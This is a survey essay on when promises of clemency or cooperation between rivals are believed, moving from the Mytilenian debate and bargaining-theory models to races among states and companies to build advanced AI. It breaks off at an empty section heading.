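# Promises to spare or cooperate with rivals in arms races and AI competition, and when they are believed

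## What a promise to spare a rival is, and why it may not be believed

A state or company that is ahead in a contest can promise to leave a rival unharmed if the rival gives up, or to give it a share of what the winner gains. Besieging armies have made such offers to cities, and governments have made them to rebels. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether a government or company close to building systems far more capable than people could make similar promises to the rivals behind it, and whether those rivals would believe them. The central difficulty already appears in the Athenian assembly's debate in 427 BC over the city of Mytilene.

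Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, was an ally of Athens that had kept its own walls and fleet. Its revolt during Athens's war with Sparta failed. In *The Mitylenian Debate*, part of his history of the war (3.36–50), Thucydides says the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children. It sent a galley with the order to Paches, the general there. By the next day many citizens regretted the vote, and the assembly met again.

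Cleon, who had carried the first motion, defended it. He argued that a subject city weighs the gains from a successful revolt against the losses from a failed one. If success brought freedom and failure brought nothing very terrible, every city would rebel on the slightest pretext. Athens would then lose money and lives fighting one city after another, and each victory would leave it with a ruined town that could pay no revenue. He wanted an example that would teach the other allies that the penalty for rebellion was death.

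Diodotus set aside the question of guilt and argued from Athens's interest. He doubted that the death penalty deters anyone, because nobody rebels without expecting to succeed. He also said that a city that has revolted and sees it will lose comes to terms while it can still repay Athens's costs and go on paying tribute. Without that prospect, every city would prepare better and hold out to the last, since it would be "all one whether it surrender late or soon". He added that the common people of Mytilene had handed over the town as soon as they got arms. If Athens killed them, the common people elsewhere, who had so far been its friends, would side with the oligarchs who led revolts.

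Cleon and Diodotus both feared that Athens would be left with ruined towns, Cleon because leniency would encourage revolts and Diodotus because harshness would prolong sieges. Both could have been right, since a harsh policy might make revolts rarer but also harder to end. The better choice would then depend on which effect was larger. We can't tell from Thucydides, because he reports the arguments in his own words, and one vote about one city allows no comparison with cities that Athens treated differently.

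Diodotus won on a nearly equal show of hands. A second galley, which set out a day and a night after the first, reached the island just after Paches had read the original order, in time to prevent the massacre. The Athenians still executed more than a thousand men whom Paches had sent to Athens as the ringleaders, pulled down Mytilene's walls and took its ships. They divided the land of Lesbos, except that of one loyal city, into 3,000 allotments, reserved 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenians, who collected rent from the Lesbians who had owned it. A would-be rebel in another city could have concluded that surrender would save most lives, but not the city's land, walls or ships.

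### Three different promises

Diodotus was defending a promise to *a rival that yields before it has lost*. In return for such a promise, the stronger side gets an early surrender and avoids the expense of a siege. The promise works because the stronger side treats those who yield better than those who hold out. Killing everyone removes that difference. So does sparing everyone, because a city that expects the same mild terms at the end loses little by resisting first.

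The Mytilenians themselves were in a different position because Paches already held their city. Mercy to *a rival already beaten* cannot win any further surrender from that rival, but living subjects pay revenue, and other cities are watching. If mercy is announced in advance, it may even encourage resistance, which was Cleon's complaint. A "clemency promise" is a promise not to destroy, punish or exploit a rival that yields or loses, so the term covers both cases.

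A cooperation promise is a promise to help a rival or to give it part of the benefits, technology or power at stake. Nobody in Athens proposed this for Mytilene. To keep a clemency promise, the winner only has to refrain from acting, but it has to refrain for good, and it can change its mind on any day. A cooperation promise requires repeated deliveries, each of which is a sacrifice for the giver and may strengthen a competitor. But the rival can see whether a delivery has arrived, and know-how is hard to take back once it has been handed over.

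### The assurance inside a threat

Thomas Schelling generalized Diodotus's point about timing in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A threat influences people by giving them a choice. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also understands "And if you stop I won't". If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. The second half of the message is the assurance, a promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies.

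An assurance is easier to believe when the demand is to stay put than when it is to give something up. A target told to stay put can test the assurance every day by doing so and not being shot, but one told to give something up has to act first and find out afterwards whether another demand follows. Schelling's example is an order to move back a mile, with the assurance that no order to move back a second mile will come. He thought only a long record of keeping one's word could demonstrate this in advance. A demand that a rival abandon an AI project would raise the same difficulty.

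A target that gives in to a threat may still doubt that it will be spared. The standard bargaining theory of war assumes that a coercer who has got what it wanted has no reason to take on the burden of punishing the target, but Pauly (2025) rejects this assumption in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear weapons programmes. Coercers usually have several demands, so a target that gives way on one may be punished over the others. Other states may punish the target whatever the first coercer decides. A concession can also reveal misdeeds the coercer did not know about and lead to new threats. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem that steps which make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable.

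Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), trace the same tension to power. A stronger state can carry out its threats more easily, but it can also more easily harm a target that has complied. They cite Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War. According to Christensen, the American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 convinced Mao that war with the United States was coming anyway, so he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

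This might help to explain why powerful states' threats often fail. In the counts Pauly collects, American threats succeeded in only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and threats by stronger coercers in general succeeded in 36 per cent. These figures are consistent with the idea that strong states have trouble reassuring their targets, but they do not establish it, since threats also fail when the target thinks they are bluffs or cares more about the issue than the coercer does. An assurance also does not have to be completely credible to work. As Pauly notes, every concession is a bet, and a target may accept fairly poor odds that the coercer will keep its word if the punishment for refusing is bad enough.

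### Why an honest promise can still fail

Even if the stronger side means what it promises, the promise may fail because of what the political scientist James Fearon called a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing will stop that side from doing so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer was that each side hides its strength and has reasons to bluff. Better information would solve that problem but not a commitment problem.

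Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 in the fighting, so each can expect 40. By next year B will have grown stronger and would win nine times in ten. B offers a permanent deal under which A keeps 45 and B takes 55. Both would get more than the 40 they can expect from fighting today. But next year B could expect 80 from a war (90 minus the 10 lost in fighting) and A could expect nothing, so B would gain by breaking the agreement. A can foresee this, so it attacks now, while its chances are even. This is a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. It can happen even if B is sincere today and A has not misjudged B, because B will have a reason to break its promise once it is stronger.

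Fearon described several kinds of commitment problem. Powell (2006) argued that they are closely related and share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A lead in AI could produce such a shift. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the argument to a country that promises not to threaten other countries' survival. They call the difficulty in the example above the power shift problem. A penalty large enough to restrain a government today may look trivial beside what it could gain after a breakthrough. They also describe a "type shift" problem. New leaders take over, and existing leaders change, perhaps most of all when they acquire great power. Even a rival that trusts the current leaders completely therefore has to consider who will be in charge when the promise must be kept.

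### Two reputations

When no court or superior power can enforce a promise, the promiser's past conduct may make it believable instead. That conduct can create two kinds of reputation, which people often confuse. A reputation for resolve is the belief that an actor carries out its threats, while a reputation for restraint is the belief that it does not exploit those who comply. Cleon wanted Athens to be known for resolve, whereas Diodotus wanted would-be rebels to know that they could still come to terms.

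An actor can build a reputation for both punishing defiance and showing restraint if it always punishes rivals who defy it and never harms those who comply. Harming a rival that has complied damages the actor's reputation for restraint and does nothing to show that it punishes defiance. Sparing a rival that fought to the end is more ambiguous, because it may look like weakness and gives only indirect evidence about how the actor would treat a rival that gave in at once.

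Cebul and colleagues argue that a reputation for restraint matters most for powerful states, because their power makes their threats believable and their assurances doubtful. In their survey experiment, Americans who read about an imaginary dispute with China found Chinese assurances more credible when China had a history of restraint. An older objection, which they attribute to Jonathan Mercer, is that observers often put a state's good behaviour down to its circumstances, so the state earns no lasting credit. A rival that knows why the winner was merciful last time (for example, because it needed the tax revenue or feared a third party) will ask whether the same reason still holds.

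Others also remember broken promises to cooperate. Schelling quotes a reply the Romans received in Spain shortly after they had declined to defend their ally Saguntum against Hannibal, who destroyed it. When they asked the Volciani, a Spanish people, to join them against Carthage, an elder advised them to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. The answer hurt because Rome still needed allies. Reputation can restrain an actor only while it will later want other people's trust.

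### What may be different about AI

Athens was still fighting Sparta and ruled other cities that might rebel, so it could still benefit from a reputation for accepting early surrender. The winner of a contest over AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a possibility that Patell and Guest discuss. This means the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state with that advantage would expect no later contest in which its reputation mattered, so reputation would no longer restrain it. Game theorists call this a last-period problem.

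Outside penalties would also weaken. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, treats ostracism and lost trade as the main penalties for breaking a treaty. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could withstand both. Patell and Guest think even a dominant state would have some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that this reason is probably too weak to make the promise credible on its own.

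Whether anyone could gain such an advantage is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from those who expect it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that the military lead would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a sole possessor of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes such an advantage in a game model, in which the first to develop a controllable general AI dominates the loser absolutely and the loser cannot retaliate. The model shows what would follow from this dominance but gives no reason to expect it.

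The main objection concerns nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself contends that advanced AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on what even a technologically dominant state can impose on others. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, summarises them as arguing that a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Such a strike against 400 warheads would leave 20. AI may also help the side hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception as well as detection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,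 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that others hold that spies would soon erase any lead.

Much depends on the size of the lead. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, so that a country well ahead could build the means of a disarming strike before its rivals built countermeasures. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that there is no point at which a one-week lead wins everything, so a follower that stays close is unlikely to lose its independence. These are all forecasts about weapons that do not exist, and the sceptics' case is firmer only because it starts from existing arsenals.

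A rival has to decide what to do before the dispute is settled. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. But uncertainty can also make a promise easier to accept. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states, and that each doubt reduces the reassurance needed to keep the adversary from attacking. The adversary may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to hold only until then, and the leader again has to worry about a later contest.

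## Game models of yielding, mercy and reputation

Game theorists model a decision like this rival's by specifying what each side can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Such a model can show whether an argument about promises is logically consistent and which assumption it depends on. Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish how often real governments or companies meet that assumption.

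### The rival's choice

Suppose a leader and a weaker rival contest a prize worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, the rival wins with probability 0.3, and fighting reduces its payoff by 10 whether it wins or loses. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the rival. The leader promises to let the rival keep something worth 40 if it yields. If the leader breaks its promise, the rival is left with nothing.

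A rival that thinks the leader will keep its word with probability q expects 40q from yielding. It yields when 40q is at least the 20 it expects from fighting, so the threshold is q = 0.5. This gives a numerical example of Pauly's remark that a target may accept fairly poor odds. The threshold depends on the expected payoff from fighting as well as on the terms promised. A rival with only a 0.2 chance of winning would expect 10 from fighting and would yield at q = 0.25. Better terms can also make up for doubt. If q were only 0.4, the original rival could still yield if the terms were worth 50.

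Rivals that suffer less from fighting have to get better terms. If the war's damage to this rival were 2 instead of 10, its threshold would rise to 0.7. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, derives a general version of this from a model in which a central power demands payments from two subordinates. In equilibrium, the centre's maximum demand is lower for a subordinate that suffers less from fighting.

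Suppose the leader also spares rivals that fight and lose, leaving them something worth 20. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 34, and the threshold rises to 34/40 = 0.85. The rival therefore needs much more trust to accept the same surrender terms. If beaten rivals could keep more than about 28.6, the rival would fight even if it trusted the leader completely. Mercy to beaten rivals can increase resistance, as Cleon feared, even though mercy to those who yield reduces it.

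Mercy to the beaten does less harm if the rival doubts that promise too. If it gives both promises the same probability q of being kept, it compares 40q from yielding with 20 + 14q from fighting, and the threshold for yielding is about 0.77. Past mercy may also change q. A rival that trusted the leader with probability 0.4 would have fought at the old threshold of 0.5. If seeing beaten cities left standing raised its trust to 0.9, it would yield even at the new threshold of 0.85. The calculation assumes that the rival knows its chances and cares only about what it ends up with. Pride, or a wish to punish an insulting offer, would raise every threshold.

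### The victor's choice

To estimate q, the rival has to work out what the leader will want to do once the rival has yielded. Suppose fighting reduces the leader's payoff by 20, so that a fight is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to it. A surrender on the promised terms is worth 60, because the rival keeps 40 of the prize. If the leader breaks its promise, it takes all 100, so its one-time gain from betrayal, G, is 40. But if future rivals hear of the betrayal and refuse to yield, the leader gets 50 from each later contest instead of 60, a loss, L, of 10 each time.

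The leader will not weigh the next contest as heavily as the present one, because it may never happen and because the leader may care less about it. Let δ (a number between 0 and 1) be the weight of the next contest relative to the present one. The next contest then adds δL to the cost of betrayal, the one after it δ²L, and so on. These terms sum to δL/(1−δ), and the leader keeps its word if

G ≤ δL/(1−δ).

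With L = 10, the right-hand side is 40 when δ is 0.8, so this leader just finds it worthwhile to keep its promise, but only 2.5 when δ is 0.2. If δ is only the chance that another contest follows each one, the expected number of later contests is δ/(1−δ), which is four when δ is 0.8 and a quarter when δ is 0.2.

A leader can make its promise easier to keep by promising less. If the terms are worth T to the rival, the leader gains T by betraying it and loses 50 − T for each later rival that fights. Putting these into the condition gives T ≤ 50δ.

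| Weight of the next contest (δ) | Largest gain from betrayal that reputation outweighs, if L = 10 | Most generous terms the leader will keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 10 |

A rival that could get 20 by fighting would refuse anything less. So if δ is below 0.4, the leader would break any deal the rival would accept, although both would do better with a deal than with a fight.

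Cebul and colleagues describe this use of reputation as a kind of collateral, in which an actor stakes its future gains on its present conduct. The collateral is worth this much only if every later rival learns of the betrayal, blames the leader for it and never trusts the leader again, and if the betrayal leaves the leader no stronger. Suppose seizing the first rival's share raised the leader's chance of beating the next one from 0.7 to 0.8. A fight would then be worth 60 to the leader, as much as a surrender on the old terms, so it would lose nothing if later rivals refused those terms.

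### When the last contest is in sight

Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly three contests. After the third, the leader has no later rival to impress, so δ is zero and it will break any promise it gains by breaking. The third rival foresees this and fights, whatever the leader did before. The leader therefore has no reason to keep its promise to the second rival, who also fights, and the same reasoning applies to the first. In this strict form of the last-period problem, no rival trusts the leader, even at the start, because everyone knows when the contests will end.

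The economist Reinhard Selten found the same pattern for threats in 1978. In his chain-store game, a monopolist with shops in several towns threatens a price war against any competitor that opens in one of them. A price war costs the monopolist more than sharing the market, so it will not start one in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter. The same reasoning then rules out a price war in each earlier town. As Treisman summarises the result, the only equilibrium is for every competitor to enter and for the monopolist to give way each time. Selten called this a paradox because he could find no flaw in the logic, yet fighting early competitors to deter later ones still seemed more sensible.

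The backward reasoning works only if both sides know which contest is the last. If neither knows, δ stays above zero and the promise-keeping condition applies. A rival is in most danger when only the leader knows, because the leader can keep every promise until it is sure it will not need another surrender, and then break the final one. A good record gives little protection against this. With a threshold of 0.5, a rival should fight if it thinks there is a more than even chance that its surrender would leave the leader with no serious opponent and that the leader would then betray it. A decisive strategic advantage would put the last rival in this position.

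### Doubt about the leader's character

In Selten's game everyone knows the monopolist's costs and profits exactly. Two papers dropped this assumption. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to explain why players try early on to appear "tough" or "benevolent". *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a costly fight against early competitors can be rational because it deters later ones.

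In Treisman's model, a centre demands 15 from each of two provinces in turn, and each side loses 10 if they fight. A strong centre can take the 15 by force. A weak one gains nothing by fighting, so it gives way in the last dispute. The provinces do not know whether the centre is strong or weak. If the second province refuses to pay, it loses 25 to a strong centre and nothing to a weak one, so it pays if the chance that the centre is strong is at least 0.6. A weak centre that gives way to the first province reveals its weakness and gets nothing from the second. If it fights the first, it loses 10 but still looks as though it may be strong and collects 15 from the second, so it imitates a strong centre.

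The same reasoning applies to a reputation for restraint. Suppose two rivals face the leader in turn, and each initially thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the leader is scrupulous and would always keep its word. Otherwise the leader is an opportunist with the payoffs set out earlier and a δ of at least 0.8. A rival yields only if its chance of fair treatment is at least 0.5, so a single rival meeting this leader once would fight. If a second rival is watching, an opportunist has a reason to keep its first promise, and in equilibrium it does so with probability 3/7. The first rival's chance of fair treatment is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so it yields. If the leader keeps that promise, the second rival's estimate that the leader is scrupulous rises from 0.3 to 0.5, just enough for it to yield too. An opportunist then betrays the second rival.

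Each additional rival halves the initial trust required. With five rivals in succession, a chance of about 3 per cent that the leader is scrupulous is enough to start the process, so even a small chance can sustain many kept promises. But only the early rivals benefit. The last rival can rely only on the chance that the leader really is scrupulous, and a record of kept promises is weak evidence of that, because an opportunist would have kept them too. Trust is also hard to restart, because a leader can prove that it spares those who yield only if somebody yields. A chain store, by contrast, can prove its toughness whenever a competitor enters.

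Treisman shows that whether mercy to those who fight ruins a reputation for resolve depends on what a strong actor would have done in the same position. If each fight halves what the centre can extract in the next, a strong centre that has fought the first province could take only 7.5 from the second, at a cost of 10. It would not fight again, so the second province would refuse to pay. If the centre gives way to the first province instead, it stays strong enough to threaten the second. When even a strong centre would concede, conceding is not a sign of weakness. Treisman's point concerns unilateral concessions to a challenger, but it also limits Cleon's argument. If Athens was short of ships and money, it could have spared a rebel city without leading the others to think it had lost the will to fight.

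### Poor information and new leaders

Later rivals may not find out what happened to earlier ones. If they learn of a betrayal only half the time, then for a leader with δ = 0.8 and L = 10, the largest gain from cheating that reputation outweighs falls from 40 to 20. They may also wrongly infer a betrayal, for instance when an ally of the leader harms a rival that surrendered. If they learn of a real breach with probability p and wrongly infer one with probability e, the limit becomes δ(p−e)L/(1−δ(1−e)). With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1 it is about 11. Mistaken blame lowers the limit because honesty protects the leader's reputation less well and because a reputation that the leader may lose by accident is worth less.

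Changes of leadership affect both sides of the bargain. If rivals attach a reputation to the person in charge, a ruler bears none of the damage to it after leaving office. An even chance of losing office before the next contest therefore lowers the ruler's δ from 0.8 to 0.4, and the limit falls from 40 to 6.7. The rival also has to consider who will be in office when it relies on the promise. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of the present government, but sees a 50 per cent chance of a successor it would trust only 30 per cent. Its overall trust is then 60 per cent, above the simple threshold of 0.5 but well below 0.85.

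Reputations can also belong to states. Cebul and colleagues cite Renshon, Dafoe and Huth's finding that reputations attach more to leaders when leaders dominate the policy in question, but can outlast an administration. As an example of a lasting state reputation, Cebul and colleagues give the United States' refusal to negotiate with non-state groups that take its citizens hostage. They add that reputations fade as past conduct becomes less informative, sometimes suddenly after a shock. Bismarck took no territory from Austria after defeating it and tied Germany into treaties that reassured its neighbours. On their account, this delayed a Franco-Russian alliance for decades, until his successors reversed his policies.

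Treisman notes that in Anne Sartori's model of diplomacy, each player's type changes at random between encounters, so no player can build a reputation for resolve. Players can still build a reputation for honesty. Any argument from a leader's record, by contrast, assumes that the leader's character or interests are stable enough for last year's conduct to be a guide to next year's.

### Promises made while power is shifting

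Reputation may be too weak to make a growing power keep a promise. Fearon's work on the commitment problem and Powell's later work give a condition for when this leads to war. In the previous section's example of states A and B, B offered a fixed division of a territory. B could instead offer A more now and less later, and Powell's condition covers such offers.

If the territory yields 10 a year for ever, and each year's income counts for 0.9 of the previous year's, the whole stream is worth 100 today. As before, war today is worth 40 to A, and B could get 80 by fighting next year, which is worth 72 today. In today's terms, a deal has to give A at least 40 and leave B with at least 72, which adds up to 112, more than the 100 available. Even if B handed over the entire first year's income, A would get 10 plus at most the 20 that B could not take by force next year, which is worth 18 today.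 That total of 28 is less than the 40 A expects from war, so A attacks.

According to *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024), war follows when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, this happens if B's chance of winning next year rises above about 77 per cent. The speed of the rise matters more than its total size. If B's chances went from 50 to 90 per cent in four equal yearly steps, a peaceful division would exist in every year. The result assumes that A can attack decisively now and that B cannot bind itself or slow its own growth.

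Debs points out that in this model, the state whose promise is in doubt is the one that is weaker today and growing. For a shift in power of a given size, war is less likely if the rising state starts out stronger. The model therefore does not show that strength alone makes a state's promises unbelievable. A leader whose lead is still growing is both stronger and rising, and on Powell's reasoning its rivals have more to fear from that growth than from the lead it already has.

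### Why weak targets resist strong challengers

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers an explanation that does not depend on a shift in power. A target that gives in may gain a reputation for yielding, which attracts further demands. To avoid this, it may fight a war it expects to lose. Suppose the rival from the first example is sure that the leader will honour the terms worth 40, but thinks there is a 0.8 probability that surrender would bring a new demand, which would reduce its payoff by 30, and that fighting would prevent one. Surrender is then worth 40 − (0.8 × 30) = 16, less than the 20 it expects from fighting.

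A challenger that understood this could secure the rival's surrender by adding a side payment of 4. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend not to see the need. If the leader put the chance of a further demand at 0.3, it would think surrender worth 31 to the rival and would add nothing. His example is the Soviet ultimatum to Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a border further from Leningrad, and conceded little because he did not believe the Finns would stand up to Soviet power. Finland refused, fought for more than three months and ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for, while the Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers.

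Sechser's model depends mainly on one assumption. According to Debs, it assumes that the two states disagree about how likely a second encounter is, that the weaker state thinks it more likely, and that the disagreement grows with the imbalance of power. Most bargaining models assume that both sides hold the same belief about this. Debs also notes that in standard reputation models the stronger party usually has more reason to protect its reputation, because it has more commitments around the world.

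Cebul and colleagues agree that fear of future demands drives resistance, but give a simpler reason for it. The target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by yielding and fights to keep what it can, rather than to discourage the challenger. In the first example, this is a rival whose q is below 0.5. The two accounts differ when resistance would not discourage the challenger. In Sechser's model the target should then give in sooner, because it no longer has a reason for a costly stand, while Cebul and colleagues' account implies that it should still resist. Both accounts imply that a record of restraint would help, and both fit Sechser's later statistical finding that resistance was more common where further demands were more likely.

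Debs questions whether distrust leads to war if the target can bargain. In Debs's model, a proposer and a receiver divide a prize in each of two periods, and the receiver can fight instead of accepting. The proposer does not know how resolved the receiver is. Accepting a poor offer in the first period reveals that the receiver is weak, and the proposer then asks for more in the second. The receiver expects this, so it holds out for more in the first period. Debs finds that war is just as likely when the proposer can bind itself for both periods as when it cannot. Distrust changes the timing of the payments. For example, a receiver that wanted 20 in total and expected to lose the later half would ask for all 20 at once.

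This is a serious objection to the claim that strong states fail because nobody believes their assurances. But in Debs's model the receiver can fight as well in the second period as in the first. A city that has opened its gates, or a state that has dismantled its weapons, is less able to refuse the next demand, and the victor may take back whatever it gave in advance. The result applies best to rivals that can yield a little at a time and remain able to fight.

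Debs does find another danger in unequal power. When the proposer is unsure of the receiver's military capabilities, it may be tempted to make a harsh offer and risk war, because a quick victory would end the need for concessions. The strong side then passes up a settlement it could have had, and a more believable promise would not change its decision.

Strong states may also ask for too much, which could help explain the low success rates that Pauly collected. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a single encounter, in which assurances about later conduct play no part. Suppose a modest demand worth 40 is sure to succeed, while a large one worth 60 succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to war. A coercer that would get nothing from war makes the modest demand. One that would get 30 from war expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 from the large demand, so it makes that demand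 and fails four times in ten.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, ask when a state gains by adding an assurance to a threat. Threats are useful in most disputes because both sides usually prefer any of several settlements to war, and a state can get a better one by convincing its rival that it won't accept less. Assurances matter only where war would otherwise break out. They identify two such situations, one in which power is shifting, as in Powell's condition, and one in which the two sides place too little value on compromise. For example, a rival that valued half of a holy city at only 15 but expected 20 from fighting would prefer war to an even split.

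According to Cebul and colleagues, Kydd and McManus make assurances believable by assuming that leaders are punished politically at home for breaking a public promise. In the promise-keeping condition, this penalty is added to the reputational loss. With δ at 0.2 and L at 10, the reputational loss outweighs gains only up to 2.5, so a leader who could gain 40 by betrayal would need to expect a penalty of at least 37.5 to keep the promise. In a final contest, the penalty would have to cover the whole 40. Cebul and colleagues note doubts about whether voters punish leaders this reliably. Voters may also forgive a betrayal that has made their country richer or safer. Kydd and McManus also cover false assurances, and the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 is one of their two cases.

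### Separate promises to allied rivals

A leader facing several rivals can use promises to turn them against one another. Suppose there are two rivals, each with the same prospects as in the first example, so each expects 20 if it fights alone. If they fight together, each keeps its independence with probability 0.6 and expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If neither believes the leader, surrender is worth nothing to them and both fight.

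Now the leader offers each of them terms worth 40, and both believe it. If both fight, each gets 50, but a rival that fights while its ally surrenders gets only 20. Each will therefore fight only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to fight. If their confidence in each other drops below this, both surrender and get 40 instead of 50, even though the leader has told no lies and keeps its word to both.

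The leader can do better still by treating the two rivals differently. It might offer one rival 55, more than the 50 that rival would get from the alliance even if it trusted its ally completely. The other rival is then alone and will settle for 20. The leader gives away a total of 75, less than the 80 it would have given away with two equal offers. Treisman quotes similar advice from Machiavelli, who thought it foolish to yield to a single threatening enemy but wise, when facing several, to give one of them some territory to separate it from the rest.

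The favoured rival takes a large risk by accepting 55 in place of 50. It should do so only if it believes the leader will keep its word with a probability of at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a lone rival. Once the alliance has broken up, the favoured rival too could get only 20 by fighting, so the leader could cut its terms to that level and gain 35. The favoured rival is best protected by an ally that has not yet decided and can see how the leader treats it. It loses this protection if the leader makes both deals in secret and at the same time. The rivals could promise each other not to settle separately, but then each would also depend on the other's word.

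These results depend on what each rival expects the other to do. Such expectations matter just as much when people consider rising against a government. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024) finds that a regime's gain from a reputation that deters uprisings depends almost entirely on its opponents' uncertainty about one another's actions. When opponents have no doubts about what others believe, the advantage of acting together outweighs the effect of the regime's reputation.

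A public betrayal can remove such doubts and unite rivals. If later rivals responded by fighting in pairs, the leader's probability of winning each contest would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and the value of a fight to the leader would fall from 50 to 20. Its loss per later contest would rise from 10 to 40. The leader would then keep a promise it could gain 40 by breaking if δ were at least 0.5, compared with 0.8 against isolated rivals.

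## Models of rivals racing to build advanced AI

In the games described so far, a rival chose between yielding and fighting. Rivals racing to build advanced AI also choose how much danger to accept to finish first. A promise about what the winner will do for the losers can affect that choice long before anyone wins.

### How much a team minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work on AI races extends this model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

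A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds the other team succeeding. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at

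s = μ/(en),

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.) The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so any fall in enmity reduces it until it reaches zero.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. They do not model promises, but a believed promise to share would have the same effect, because it raises what a team expects to get if another team wins. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, and each would get nothing from the other's victory. Each then promises the other benefits worth 0.4 if it wins. Their formulas give these results:

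| How far each team believes the promise | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| As an even chance | 0.8 | 38% | 59% |
| Completely | 0.6 | 17% | 48% |

The same promise reduces the risk of disaster less when more teams are racing. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 67 per cent when the promise is fully believed.

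The table assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing, which might be true of a new medical treatment but not of money or territory. If the winner had to give up 0.4 of its prize, winning would be worth less and teams would have even less reason to hurry. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities and fully believe the promise to share, the chance of disaster would then fall to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to a promise to share winnings.

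Even teams that care only about themselves gain from exchanging promises to share the benefits of winning. In the two-team example without knowledge of capabilities, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.58 when both believe the promise and sharing does not reduce the winner's payoff. The gain in safety depends on what the teams believe during the race, not on whether the winner later shares. This creates the usual commitment problem, and e will stay at 1 for a rival that expects the winner to keep everything.

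The table also shows that information makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call a surprising result. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when the race is close. This is a problem for a team that wants to be trusted, since it would normally have to show others what it is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of agreements.

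*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two findings are compatible. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once, and ignorance stops it from reacting to a close competitor. An agreement to go slowly has to last, and a firm that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still keeping to it.

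### A signalling game between a leader and its rival

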